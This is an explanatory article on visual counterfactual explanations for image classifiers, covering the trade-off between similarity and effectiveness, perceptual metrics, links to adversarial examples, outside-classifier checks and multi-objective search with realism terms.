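# Similarity and effectiveness in visual explanations, and the trade-off between them

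## The two criteria and the basic search problem

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog, healthy or diseased tissue, or smiling or not smiling. It learns to do this by adjusting millions of numerical weights to fit labelled examples, and nobody can tell from the weights alone why it put a particular picture in a particular class. A visual counterfactual explanation answers that question with an altered version of the picture that the same classifier puts in a different class. Comparing the two pictures shows what had to change.

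This form of explanation comes from work on automated decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused because her income was £30,000 and would have agreed if it had been £45,000. She can use this without knowing how the bank's model works. Their experiments used tables with a handful of numbers per person, and they thought more research was needed before anyone could rely on such explanations for images.

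For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a face "not smiling". The photograph is the original image, and the classifier whose decision is in question is the explained classifier. A search program then produces a counterfactual image, which shows the same face with the corners of the mouth slightly raised. The explained classifier labels this image "smiling", which is the target class. The developers would hope to see this change. If only the cheeks had become rounder, they would have learned that rounder cheeks alone can change the label, which would be less welcome.

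A heatmap, the more familiar kind of visual explanation, colours the regions of the original image that contributed most to the decision. On this face it would probably highlight the mouth, but it wouldn't show what about the mouth mattered, such as its curve, the teeth or a shadow under the lip. The counterfactual image shows the change itself. As Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, this can also be a change of colour or image quality, which a heatmap may miss.

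A counterfactual image has to meet two criteria. The first is similarity (also called proximity), which means the image should stay close to the original. The second is effectiveness (also called validity), which means it should produce the intended change in the output of the classifier being explained.

If similarity were not required, any image of the target class would qualify as an explanation. A classifier would label a photograph of a different person laughing on a beach "smiling", but the hair, age, light and background would have changed along with the mouth, so the viewer could not tell which of them the classifier responded to. Bender and colleagues make the same objection to picking an arbitrary image from the far side of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier is undecided between two classes. If effectiveness were not required, the best answer would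 be the original image, because it is at distance zero, but it would carry no information about the classifier.

### Two ways of writing the search

Write $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the counterfactual image, $f$ for the explained classifier, $y'$ for the output wanted and $d$ for some measure of distance between images. The constrained form of the search is

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'.$$

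Among all the images with the wanted output, take the nearest one. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers with algorithms for the task, set this beside a weighted form:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $f(x')$ is a number, such as a score or a probability, and $\lambda$ is a positive weight. The left-hand term is a classification loss, which penalizes missing the wanted output. The right-hand term penalizes changes to the original.

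The weighted form is used because it is easy to solve. A program can compute which small changes to the pixels would lower the weighted sum, make them, and repeat. It can't search the decision boundary directly for the nearest point, because a neural network supplies no formula for that boundary. The repeated adjustment is gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the network, except that here the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes. Wachter and colleagues used a standard training algorithm for it. They started each search from several random points, because a single run can get stuck in a local minimum, and kept the best result.

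The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for missing the wanted output relative to the penalty for distance from the original. When $\lambda$ is large, the search moves farther to avoid a miss, while a small $\lambda$ keeps it near the original and may stop it before the class has changed. Wachter and colleagues solved the problem repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the output was close enough to the goal. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, so does the penalty for a miss of any size, and the weighted problem turns back into the constrained one.

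Papers differ in which term they weight. In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) multiply the distance by $\lambda$, so raising it pulls the image back towards the original, and a weight of 4 in one convention is equivalent to 1/4 in the other. They add that too much emphasis on similarity can produce adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to see that still change the classifier's output. Partly for this reason, many methods for images add realism as a third criterion, meaning that the counterfactual image should look like a real image from the data.

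### Measuring effectiveness

The most common measure is the flip rate, the share of counterfactual images in a test that the explained classifier assigns to a different class. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes two versions in its online survey of evaluation measures. An untargeted counterfactual can be assigned to any class other than the original, while a targeted one must be assigned to a class chosen beforehand. This makes no difference with two classes but a large difference with ten, since an image meant to change from "3" to "8" can easily be classified as "9" instead.

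The flip rate counts an image with a probability of 0.51 for the target class the same as one with 0.99. Papers therefore also report the target probability, which is the probability that the explained classifier gives to the target class, averaged over the test images. But this average doesn't show how many images flipped. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, half the counterfactual images reach 0.99 and the other half stop at 0.41. The mean is 0.70, the same as if every image had reached 0.70, but the flip rate is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. It makes sense to report both numbers, as *DocVCE* (2025) does for a method that alters images of documents.

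### Measuring similarity

An image can be represented as a list of pixel values, and the simplest distances compare two lists entry by entry. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences. The L2 distance squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root. Suppose one edit changes a single pixel by 100 and another changes a hundred pixels by 1 each. Both edits have an L1 distance of 100 from the original, but the L2 distance is 100 for the first and only 10 for the second. A search that minimises L2 therefore tends to spread small changes over many pixels.

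Neither distance accounts for what the pixels depict. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, showed this by distorting a photograph of a boat in five ways, each tuned to give nearly the same mean squared error (the squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixels). A blurred version looked clearly worse than one that was only slightly brightened, even though their errors were nearly equal.

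Their alternative is SSIM, the structural similarity index. It slides a small window over both images and compares three things in each position: the average brightness $\mu$, the contrast $\sigma$, and the structure, meaning whether the pixels in the two windows rise and fall together, which the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ captures. For windows $x$ and $y$ the product of the three comparisons comes to

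$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable in dark or flat regions. The average over all windows is the score for the image, and it reaches its maximum of 1 only when the two images are identical. The brightened boat scored 0.99 and the blurred one 0.71.

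LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images using a neural network already trained for another purpose, usually to recognise objects. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. The network processes both images, and its internal units respond with different strengths at each place in each image. LPIPS is the weighted squared difference between the two sets of responses, averaged over places and summed over the network's layers. It is a distance, so a lower value means the images are more similar. The weights were learned from the judgments of people who saw a small image patch with two damaged versions of it and chose the version closer to the original.

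People do not always agree on such choices, and a human judge scored 73.9% on Zhang and colleagues' measure of agreement. L2 scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%, so SSIM had no advantage over plain pixel distance on this test. Three object-recognition networks scored between 67.0% and 68.9%, even without weights fitted to human choices. The networks therefore matched human choices better than L2 or SSIM did, but the test differed from the way counterfactual papers use LPIPS. It used patches of 64 by 64 pixels, altered by blur, noise, shifts, compression and the flaws of image-processing software. It did not ask people to judge whether a new smile or new hair changes a face more.

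### Similarity, minimality and sparsity

Similarity is a matter of degree. Minimality is stricter and requires that no smaller change would also have changed the output. If a counterfactual image raises the corners of the mouth by five pixels when three would have been enough, it is still similar to the original but not minimal. A counterfactual is sparse if few pixels, regions or features change, however much each one changes.

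These demands can favour different answers. Verma and colleagues note a possible trade-off between the number of features that change and the total amount of change, and the experiments of Wachter and colleagues contain an example. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, LSAT admission test score and race, and then asked what would have led to an exactly average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and a test score of 48, the network predicted better-than-average grades. With an L2 distance, scaled to the spread of each feature, the nearest answer lowered the grade average to 3.5 and the test score to 33.1. With a scaled L1 distance, it lowered only the test score, to 32.4. Each answer is the nearest under its own distance, so calling an answer "minimal" means little without stating which distance was minimised.

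For images, Bender and colleagues prefer sparsity to proximity. They imagine a face on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest edit that changes its classification could consist of faint changes to unrelated pixels across the picture, but they would rather see one larger, distinct change to the mouth. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) goes further and reports no proximity scores, on the grounds that an edit made of many small, scattered changes scores well but gives the user no information.

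Papers do not always observe these distinctions. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) uses L1 for proximity and LPIPS for what it calls sparsity. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) treats a low LPIPS, together with a second similarity score, as evidence of both sparsity and proximity. But LPIPS measures similarity and does not count changes of any kind, so it cannot establish sparsity on its own. The confusion may do little harm in practice, since L1 and LPIPS ranked the methods compared in *Looking in the mirror* in much the same order.

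### A worked example

A classifier simple enough to solve by hand shows how the two criteria interact. It computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight, then adding the products and a constant. The weights form a vector of length 1. The classifier predicts the target class if the score is positive and the other class if it is negative, so the decision boundary is at zero. The target probability is the logistic function of the score, $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. The original image has a score of −2, which gives a target probability of 0.12.

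Because the weight vector has length 1, moving the image one unit of L2 distance in the direction of that vector raises the score by exactly 1. No other direction raises it faster, and a step at right angles adds distance without changing the score. The search therefore only has to choose the distance $t$ to move in the direction of the weight vector, which gives a score of $t - 2$.

In the constrained form, moving the image 2 units brings it to the boundary, where the probability is 0.50, and any step beyond that flips the class. A probability of 0.73 requires 3 units, and 0.95 requires 5. The third unit raises the probability by 0.23, and the fourth and fifth together raise it by 0.22.

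(The figure of 2 units holds for L2. Suppose there are just two pixels, with weights 0.8 and 0.6. The nearest boundary point in L2 changes them by 1.6 and 1.2. The nearest in L1 changes the first pixel by 2.5 and leaves the second alone, which is sparser, and farther away in L2.)

For the weighted form, set the goal at a score of 3, the one with a probability of 0.95. That goal lies 5 units away, so with the squared distance as the penalty the search has to minimise

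$$\lambda\,(t-5)^2 + t^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $t = 5\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

| Weight λ | Distance moved | Score | Target probability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | unchanged |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | undecided |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | flipped |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.73 | flipped |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | flipped |

When λ is 0.25, the search stops halfway to the decision boundary and returns an image that explains nothing, because the predicted class is unchanged. The class changes only when λ is above 2/3. When λ is 1.5, the weighted search returns the same image as the constrained search with a threshold of 0.73. Both searches follow the same curve of distance against probability, and λ and the threshold each set a point on it. Changing λ therefore does not remove the conflict between the two criteria, and no value of λ gives a probability of 0.95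 at a distance of 2.

No single value of λ suits every image. If a second original has a score of −4 and the goal stays at 3, the search with λ at 1 moves 3.5 units and stops at −0.5, short of the boundary, although the same weight flipped the first image. A method with a fixed weight will therefore tend to fail on the originals with the highest classifier confidence, and its flip rate depends partly on how many of those the test contains. Raising λ image by image, as Wachter and colleagues did, avoids this but moves the hard-to-flip images further from their originals.

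With a real network the curve is less regular, and a better search method can shift the whole curve. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports such a shift for edits to faces. It plots flip rate against pixel error, with one point per editing strength. Its method has a lower error than the baseline at any given flip rate, but for both methods the error increases with the flip rate.

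Tables that compare methods at a single setting hide this trade-off. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains detectors of faked images, points out that any method can gain effectiveness by editing more aggressively, and that a better SSIM or LPIPS score is not always preferable, because a perfect score means the method made no edit. So it runs every method at a range of strengths and compares the curves. It measures similarity with FID, the distance between the whole set of original images and the whole set of counterfactual images, instead of SSIM or LPIPS, because a small but decisive edit hardly changes those pairwise scores, while a large, irrelevant one changes them a lot.

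## Small changes that flip the classifier but explain nothing

In the worked example, the original image lay 2 units of L2 distance from the decision boundary. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If the same kind of classifier takes this photograph as input and its weights differ only in sign, each weight is 1/388 or −1/388, because the weight vector has length 1. A step of 2 units in the direction of that vector then changes each value by about 0.005, which is little more than one level on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

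That step takes the image to the decision boundary, yet a viewer could hardly tell the result from the original. Even reaching a target probability of 0.95, which takes a step of 5 units, changes each pixel value by only about three levels. The score is a sum over all 150,528 pixel values, so tiny contributions with the right signs add up to a large one. Such an image does almost perfectly on both similarity and effectiveness, but a person learns nothing from comparing it with the original.

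It is an adversarial example. Real networks are not linear, but they have the same weakness. Researchers have known since 2014 that imperceptible changes can make a network misclassify an image with high confidence (Browne and Swift, 2020, *Semantics and explanation*). *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) formulates the constrained search from the previous section and notes that its solution is an adversarial example. *Looking in the mirror* reports that several published methods for counterfactual images drift towards adversarial examples.

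### Whether the two are the same thing

Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. In both cases a program looks for the nearest input that the classifier puts in another class. The 2014 attack used the L2 distance, while Wachter and colleagues preferred a scaled L1 distance, but the choice only affects which input the program finds. Yet people regard counterfactual explanations as a way to make decisions understandable and adversarial examples as proof that the decisions are brittle. Browne and Swift call this gap the "explanatory divide".

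Wachter and colleagues had noticed the overlap and thought distance might account for it, since attacks tend to spread small changes over many inputs, whereas a useful explanation changes few. Browne and Swift reply with the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues, in which visibly changing a single pixel moved the image into at least one other class in most cases. This is the sparsest possible change, yet it explains nothing. Wachter and colleagues had also suggested that adversarial images lie outside the space of real images and so don't describe a possible world. Browne and Swift grant that such patterns are unlikely to arise by chance. But some of these images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, and an attacker can deliberately plant them in the world.

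Their own answer is that the inputs differ in meaning. An applicant knows what income is, so she can understand a decision that depended on it. She can also understand, and contest, a decision that depended on her race. The redness of a single pixel has no such meaning to anyone. They conclude that explaining image classifiers requires meaningful quantities inside the network. In their invented example, a network labels an image "building" because a hidden unit for hubcaps responds at 0.32, and a response of 0.87 would have changed the label to "car". They admit that few units are this readable. Researchers have found one that responds to sports balls, and another that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

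This argument would also imply that adding a smile to a face is meaningless. Raising the corners of the mouth changes many pixel values, none of which means anything alone, but viewers still see a smile because the meaning is in the pattern of changes. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues against the claim in two ways. Some researchers have produced apparently meaningful counterfactual images without using concepts from inside the network. Adversarial examples also exist for tables whose columns everyone understands, as when a loan applicant gets her loan by declaring two more pets than she has.

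Freiesleben's own proposal starts from a digit classifier that is always right. If the original image shows a 3, the search can still return an image of another class, say a 9 that looks much like the 3. That is a counterfactual. But nobody can fool this classifier, so it has no adversarial examples, and the two concepts cannot be identical. He defines a counterfactual as a solution of the constrained search, with any class other than the original's allowed, and an adversarial $a$ as any input with

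$$d(a, x) < \epsilon, \qquad f(a) \neq f(x), \qquad f(a) \neq y_{a,\text{true}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the attacker chooses and $y_{a,\text{true}}$ is the correct label of $a$, usually as human experts would give it. So an adversarial must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may or may not be.

The definitions also differ on distance. An attack that changes the input a little more than necessary is still an attack, and may even work better against other models, but an explanation that does so can mislead. Suppose a higher income would be enough for an applicant to get a loan, but the bank shows her a slightly more distant alternative in which she is also a man. She would conclude that her gender counted against her, even if the model doesn't use it. Freiesleben considers this difference less essential than misclassification.

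His definitions distinguish counterfactuals from adversarials, but an altered image often meets both. Training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel combinations, and images of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest input that the classifier labels differently therefore probably lies where it had no examples to learn from, and is probably misclassified. The photograph with its one-level changes, pushed just past the boundary, is both a counterfactual and an adversarial by his definitions. He and Browne and Swift thus largely agree about what the basic search does to images. He thinks it is an empirical question whether a better distance measure would yield fewer adversarials. He adds a criterion that an evaluator can check, which is whether the true class changed along with the classifier's output.

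### How close the algorithms come to each other

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the outputs of actual algorithms. They set the method of Wachter and colleagues beside two attacks, one by Carlini and Wagner and one called DeepFool. For the analysis they assumed that the model's score is approximately linear near the original, with weight vector $w$. If the original's score is $f(x)$, the target score is $s$ and $\lambda$ multiplies the squared distance, their formula for Wachter's step simplifies to

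$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

DeepFool's step is $-f(x)\,w/\lVert w \rVert^2$, and the Carlini and Wagner step is also a multiple of $w$, so under this assumption all three algorithms move the input along the same line and differ only in how far they move it. Pawelczyk and colleagues derived upper bounds on the difference, which depend on the length of $w$ and on how far the original's score is from the target score. The difference is zero when the target score is 0 and the settings match. (The $\lambda$ they print for this case doesn't follow from their own formula, which reaches the target score only as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The equivalence holds in that limit.) In the worked example, all three algorithms take the step of 2 units from the original.

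They also compared two methods that search the internal codes of a generative model, one built for explanations and one for attacks. If both use the same generative model and neither holds any feature fixed, their objectives are identical. The two outputs then lie at most $L(r_1 + r_2)$ apart, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are how far the two searches moved from the original's code and $L$ is the most the output can change per unit of distance in the code space. This bound is not very informative, because it follows from both outputs being near the original and would hold for any two methods that take small steps in the same code space.

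All the real data were tables: census records of 48,842 people, records of about 10,000 criminal defendants and 1,000 credit applications. The models were logistic regressions and neural networks, and no result violated a bound. Pawelczyk and colleagues also ranked the features by how much each algorithm changed them. On the census and defendant data, the rankings correlated at 0.90 or more within a family (gradient-based or generative), but the correlation was as low as 0.63 across families. They didn't test images, and they counted everything an attack algorithm returned as adversarial without checking the true label. Their results support the claim that the procedures are equivalent but don't affect Freiesleben's distinction.

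### Whether an adversarial image misreports the classifier

An adversarial image accurately shows a change that makes the classifier give a new label. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who traced adversarial examples to features of the training data that predict the class well but that people don't use. If they are right, a faint pattern across the face may be a good predictor of "smiling" in the training data, and an image that adds only this pattern accurately shows what the classifier relies on. An image with raised mouth corners would be easier to understand, but it could mislead people about how this classifier works.

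Other researchers explain adversarial examples differently. Szegedy and colleagues, who described them in 2014, thought that they lie in improbable regions of the input space that contain no training or test images. Tanay and Griffin (2016) place them slightly outside the real data, near a tilted decision boundary. If either account is right, the flip shows how the classifier behaves on inputs it will rarely receive, and may have little to do with why it labelled the original image as it did.

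A single flipped image is consistent with all of these accounts, so it doesn't show which is right. It shows only that this particular input gets that label. To use it as an explanation, a person would have to say what changed and predict what the same change would do to other images, and they can't do either if they can't see the change. A developer learns that the classifier is fragile, but most image networks are, so she learns little about this one.

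### Checking the flip with outside classifiers

Applying Freiesleben's criterion requires the true class of every counterfactual image, and having people label thousands of them is slow. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, August 2023) used outside classifiers instead. Other networks should change their output if an edit turns a cheetah into a leopard, but not if it exploits a quirk of one network.

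The tested counterfactual images came from a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to remove noise from images step by step. The procedure combines two earlier methods, DVCE and DiME. It adds noise to the original up to the halfway point, which preserves the rough layout, and then removes the noise. At each removal step, the gradient of the classifier being explained pushes the image towards the target class.

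DVCE contributes a step called cone projection, which needs a second, robustly trained classifier. Ordinary training minimises the error on the training images. Robust training minimises the error on the worst nearby version of each one:

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Bigl[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \text{loss}\bigl(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\bigr) \Bigr].$$

In a linear classifier, an attacker who may change every input value by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 over 150,528 values, that sum is 388 if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single value carries all the weight. Robust training therefore discourages reliance on many faint cues. Flipping a robustly trained classifier requires larger or more concentrated changes, which people are more likely to see. Cone projection rotates the robust classifier's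 gradient, where necessary, until it lies within 30 degrees of the explained classifier's gradient.

Väth and colleagues explained seven classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Madry is robustly trained and has an accuracy of 57.9%. ConvNeXt and Swin are large and accurate (87.8% and 87.3%), AlexNet is an older network (63.3%), and UnetE's training included noisy images. SimCLR learned most of its features without labels. RandomNet is an untrained AlexNet with random weights. The researchers took 50 original images from each of six classes and gave each image eleven possible target classes. With four variants of the method, this came to 92,400 generated images across the seven classifiers. The main results use only the most closely related target for each class, such as leopard for cheetah.

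Their target accuracy is the targeted flip rate. Outside agreement, which they call oracle target accuracy, is

$$\text{OTA} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f_o(c(x)) = y_t\bigr],$$

the share of all generated images $c(x)$ that an outside classifier $f_o$ assigns to the target class $y_t$. An older measure counted every image on which the explained and the outside classifier gave the same label. Väth and colleagues rejected it, because two classifiers that both still say "cheetah" would count as a success.

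| Explained classifier | Target accuracy | Outside agreement, lowest to highest | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry (robust) | 0.84 | 0.66–0.76 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.32–0.43 | 0.32 |
| UnetE | 0.99 | 0.36–0.57 | 0.32 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.95 | 0.28–0.54 | 0.29 |
| Swin | 0.90 | 0.30–0.64 | 0.29 |
| SimCLR | 0.45 | 0.07–0.20 | 0.34 |
| RandomNet | 0.00 | 0.14–0.23 | 0.26 |

(The range leaves out RandomNet as an outside classifier, since it never gave the target label.)

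On average, the outside classifiers assigned 71% of the robust classifier's images to the target class and 38% of AlexNet's, although AlexNet itself accepted 99% of them. ConvNeXt's images look better than Madry's on similarity and flip rate alone. They stayed closer to the originals, as measured by LPIPS, and flipped ConvNeXt 95% of the time, but 46% to 72% of them did not reach the target class, depending on the outside classifier. Väth and colleagues conclude that most of the ordinary classifiers yielded adversarial examples rather than the intended counterfactuals.

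That is probably right in general, but agreement can also be low because a meaningful change is too weak to move the image across another network's boundary. Agreement also depends on which outside classifier is used. ConvNeXt assigned 64% of Swin's images to the target class, while Madry assigned only 30%, so agreement partly measures how similar two classifiers are. The study also ran each classifier at only one setting, so it can't show how much of Madry's advantage would remain at equal distance.

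RandomNet's gradients are meaningless, and none of the images generated to explain it changed its prediction to the target class. Yet the outside classifiers assigned almost 20% of those images to that class. Väth and colleagues attribute this to cone projection, which added meaningful directions from the robust classifier. When they turned it off, the share fell to between 0% and 4%. They recommend discarding every image that the explained classifier doesn't assign to the target class.

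This filter removes RandomNet's images, but it doesn't solve the same problem in the other classifiers. Without cone projection, AlexNet still assigned 98% of its images to the target class, while outside agreement dropped to between 3% and 10%. Most of the visible change in AlexNet's counterfactual images had therefore depended on the robust classifier. Väth and colleagues take this as confirmation that cone projection prevents adversarial examples. It does so by using what another network has learned, so a viewer can't tell which parts of the change come from AlexNet. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) aims to explain ordinary classifiers without a robust one, using methods that locate the important region of the image.

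Väth and colleagues argue that if a classifier changes its output because of features that don't matter for the class, the method has exposed this, and users should trust the classifier less. They therefore don't regard low outside agreement as a fault of the method. Their argument holds for the average over many images, but a user with a single counterfactual image and no outside classifier to check it may not notice anything wrong. The robust classifier's outside agreement also varied with the target, falling from 71% to roughly half for less closely related targets.

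### What later work has added

Sevellec and colleagues also tried their method on a robust classifier and saw a similar loss of effectiveness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the flip rate fell from 100% for an ordinary classifier to 83.5% for the robust one. But the robust classifier gave their most realistic counterfactual images, with a FID of 55.7 against 62.5, whereas in the 2023 study Madry's FID was worse than every other classifier's except SimCLR's. The two results are compatible because Sevellec and colleagues compared the counterfactual images with real images of the target class, while Väth and colleagues compared them with the originals. A thorough change of class would therefore improve the FID in Sevellec's study and worsen it in Väth's.

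Outside classifiers have since become a regular part of evaluation, but the choice of classifier still affects the results. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) scored its images with six independently trained classifiers for fluid around the lungs, and set each one's threshold separately so that differences in calibration wouldn't distort the comparison. For one method, the flip rate ranged from 62.7% to 76.6% depending on the classifier, so a lead of a few points on a single outside classifier is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

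Bender and colleagues turned the idea into a "non-adversarial rate", which measures how many of the images that flip the explained classifier also flip another one. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* used this measure in October 2026 and found that a method can score well on it for the wrong reasons. In a test on blond hair, the rate was 96.5% for SCE, an earlier gradient-based method, and 82.7% for the paper's own method. Yet SCE often flipped the classifier by painting masks and textures onto the faces. An adversarial pattern that works on several networks still counts towards the rate, even if it has little to do with hair.

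The paper therefore gives more weight to a test that retrains the explained classifier with the counterfactual images and measures how much of the remaining error on real photographs disappears. The paper's own method removed 35.5% of that error and SCE removed 23.4%, although the SCE figure comes from a single run.

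## Realism as a third objective, and a comparison of five methods

Outside classifiers can expose an adversarial image only after the search has produced it, whereas a realism criterion can steer the search away from such images. In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) use house prices to show why similarity alone doesn't ensure realism. A model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms without adding floor area raises the valuation above that figure. Only the number of bedrooms has changed, so the altered house is still fairly ordinary among all houses, but it is unusual among houses worth more than £500,000 because its floor area is typical of cheaper ones. By the same reasoning, a counterfactual image should look like a real member of the target class, not just like some real image.

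Realism can conflict with similarity. *COUNTARFACTUALS* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) describes this conflict for tabular data, and the geometry is the same for images. If real examples are common only far from the decision boundary, a search that stops just past the boundary ends where there are few of them. Continuing to a region with many real examples takes the result farther from the original input.

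The simplest remedy is another term in the weighted objective. One candidate uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds digits well and other images badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as a penalty. Van Looveren and Klaise found that this wasn't enough. A search with the penalty turned a 5 into a "3" that changed few pixels and still looked like a 5. They therefore added a prototype, which is the average code of the $K$ training images of the target class whose codes lie nearest to the original's. Their search minimises

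$$c\,L_{\text{pred}} + \beta\lVert x'-x\rVert_1 + \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\lVert x'-\text{AE}(x')\rVert_2^2 + \theta\lVert \text{ENC}(x')-\text{proto}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ penalises a failure to change the class, AE is the autoencoder and ENC is its compressing half. In their example with the prototype term, the search changed more pixels and produced a readable 6.

Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, measured how much farther such a term moves images from the originals. They used a normalizing flow, a generative model that can compute how probable an image's code is for a given class. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, their method and two older ones all changed the classifier's prediction for every image. Their method's images were more probable,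 with a log density of −120.7 against about −134 and −136 for the others, but lay about 15% farther from the originals in L2 distance. They gave realism ten times the weight of distance on MNIST and twice the weight on photographs of faces, so the weights had to be set again for each dataset.

### Searching for every best compromise

Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, don't fix any weights between the objectives. Their search looks for the whole set of best compromises and leaves the choice to the user. This requires a way to compare images on several objectives at once, which Pareto dominance provides. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Take three invented counterfactual images of the same original:

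| Image | Change (lower is better) | Target probability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

B beats C on all three objectives, so there is no reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A changes less while B has the higher probability and looks more real. The Pareto front is the set of images that no other image dominates, which here means A and B.

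Running a weighted search with different weights can find both A and B, but it can miss other images on a front. Suppose the table also included an image D, with a change of 0.22, a target probability of 0.70 and realism of 0.45. Nothing in the table dominates D. But a mixture of 40% of A's scores and 60% of B's has the same change as D, a higher probability (0.76) and higher realism (0.54). With any positive weights, D therefore scores worse than this mixture, and so worse than at least one of A and B. A weighted search would never choose D, although a user who found A too unrealistic and B too different from the original might want it.

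Del Ser and colleagues generate their images with a GAN (generative adversarial network). A GAN consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Some generators accept a list of attributes, such as hair colour or smiling. The search changes this list by a vector $\delta$, the generator produces an image $x'$ from the result, and the search tries to minimise three quantities:

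- Change intensity, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, the L2 length of the change to the attributes.
- The negative of adversarial power, their name for effectiveness. They compute it from the cross-entropy of the classifier's output, and it falls as the output moves away from the output on the original.
- Implausibility, $D(x) - D(x')$, where $D$ is the discriminator's score for how real an image looks.

Change intensity measures change in attributes rather than in pixels. Turning brown hair blond changes one attribute but alters every pixel of the hair. Del Ser and colleagues note that SSIM between the two images could replace this measure.

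The search algorithm, NSGA-II, imitates breeding. It starts with 100 random vectors $\delta$ and makes 100 more by combining and slightly altering them. It scores the image that each vector produces and ranks the vectors. Those that no other vector dominates come first, followed by those that only the top group dominates, and so on. It breaks ties in favor of vectors in less crowded parts of the front, which keeps the results varied. The best 100 vectors form the next generation, and the search runs for 50 generations. The algorithm needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works when gradients are unavailable.

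A point can be on the front without being a counterfactual. For example, $\delta = 0$ is always on the front because no vector makes a smaller change. The user therefore has to discard the images that don't change the classifier's decision. The method of Dandl and colleagues does this automatically.

### What the fronts looked like

Del Ser and colleagues tested six classifiers, one of them for three-dimensional shapes, and discussed a single original for each.

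| Task | Labelled examples | Accuracy | Main change in the counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe or not | 300 | 94% | colour |
| Man or woman | 900 | 98% | blond hair, smile, glasses |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1,281,167 | 75% | colours of the target class |
| Chair or Xbox (3D) | 600 | 96% | denser middle |
| Cathedral or office | 540 | 98% | whitened background |
| Handwritten digit | 9,000 | 96% | missing parts of strokes |

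The fronts differed in shape. For the face, Del Ser and colleagues found little conflict between adversarial power and change intensity. No image on the front combined a change above 0.5 with low power, and small changes covered a wide range of power. The absence of large, weak changes is partly a result of how the front is selected, which excludes such images unless they look unusually real. The range among the small changes is better evidence of little conflict, but the small changes with high power were mostly implausible. For this face, effectiveness conflicted more with realism than with similarity, as one would expect if the search was drifting towards adversarial examples.

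For a photograph of a fiddler crab with "pyjama" as the target class, the search found no clearly plausible image with high adversarial power. The plausible images kept the crab's legs, while the implausible ones shared little with pyjamas except colour. For the cathedral, the images hardly differed in adversarial power. The sky changed most, turning white, and no cathedral in the training data had a completely overcast sky.

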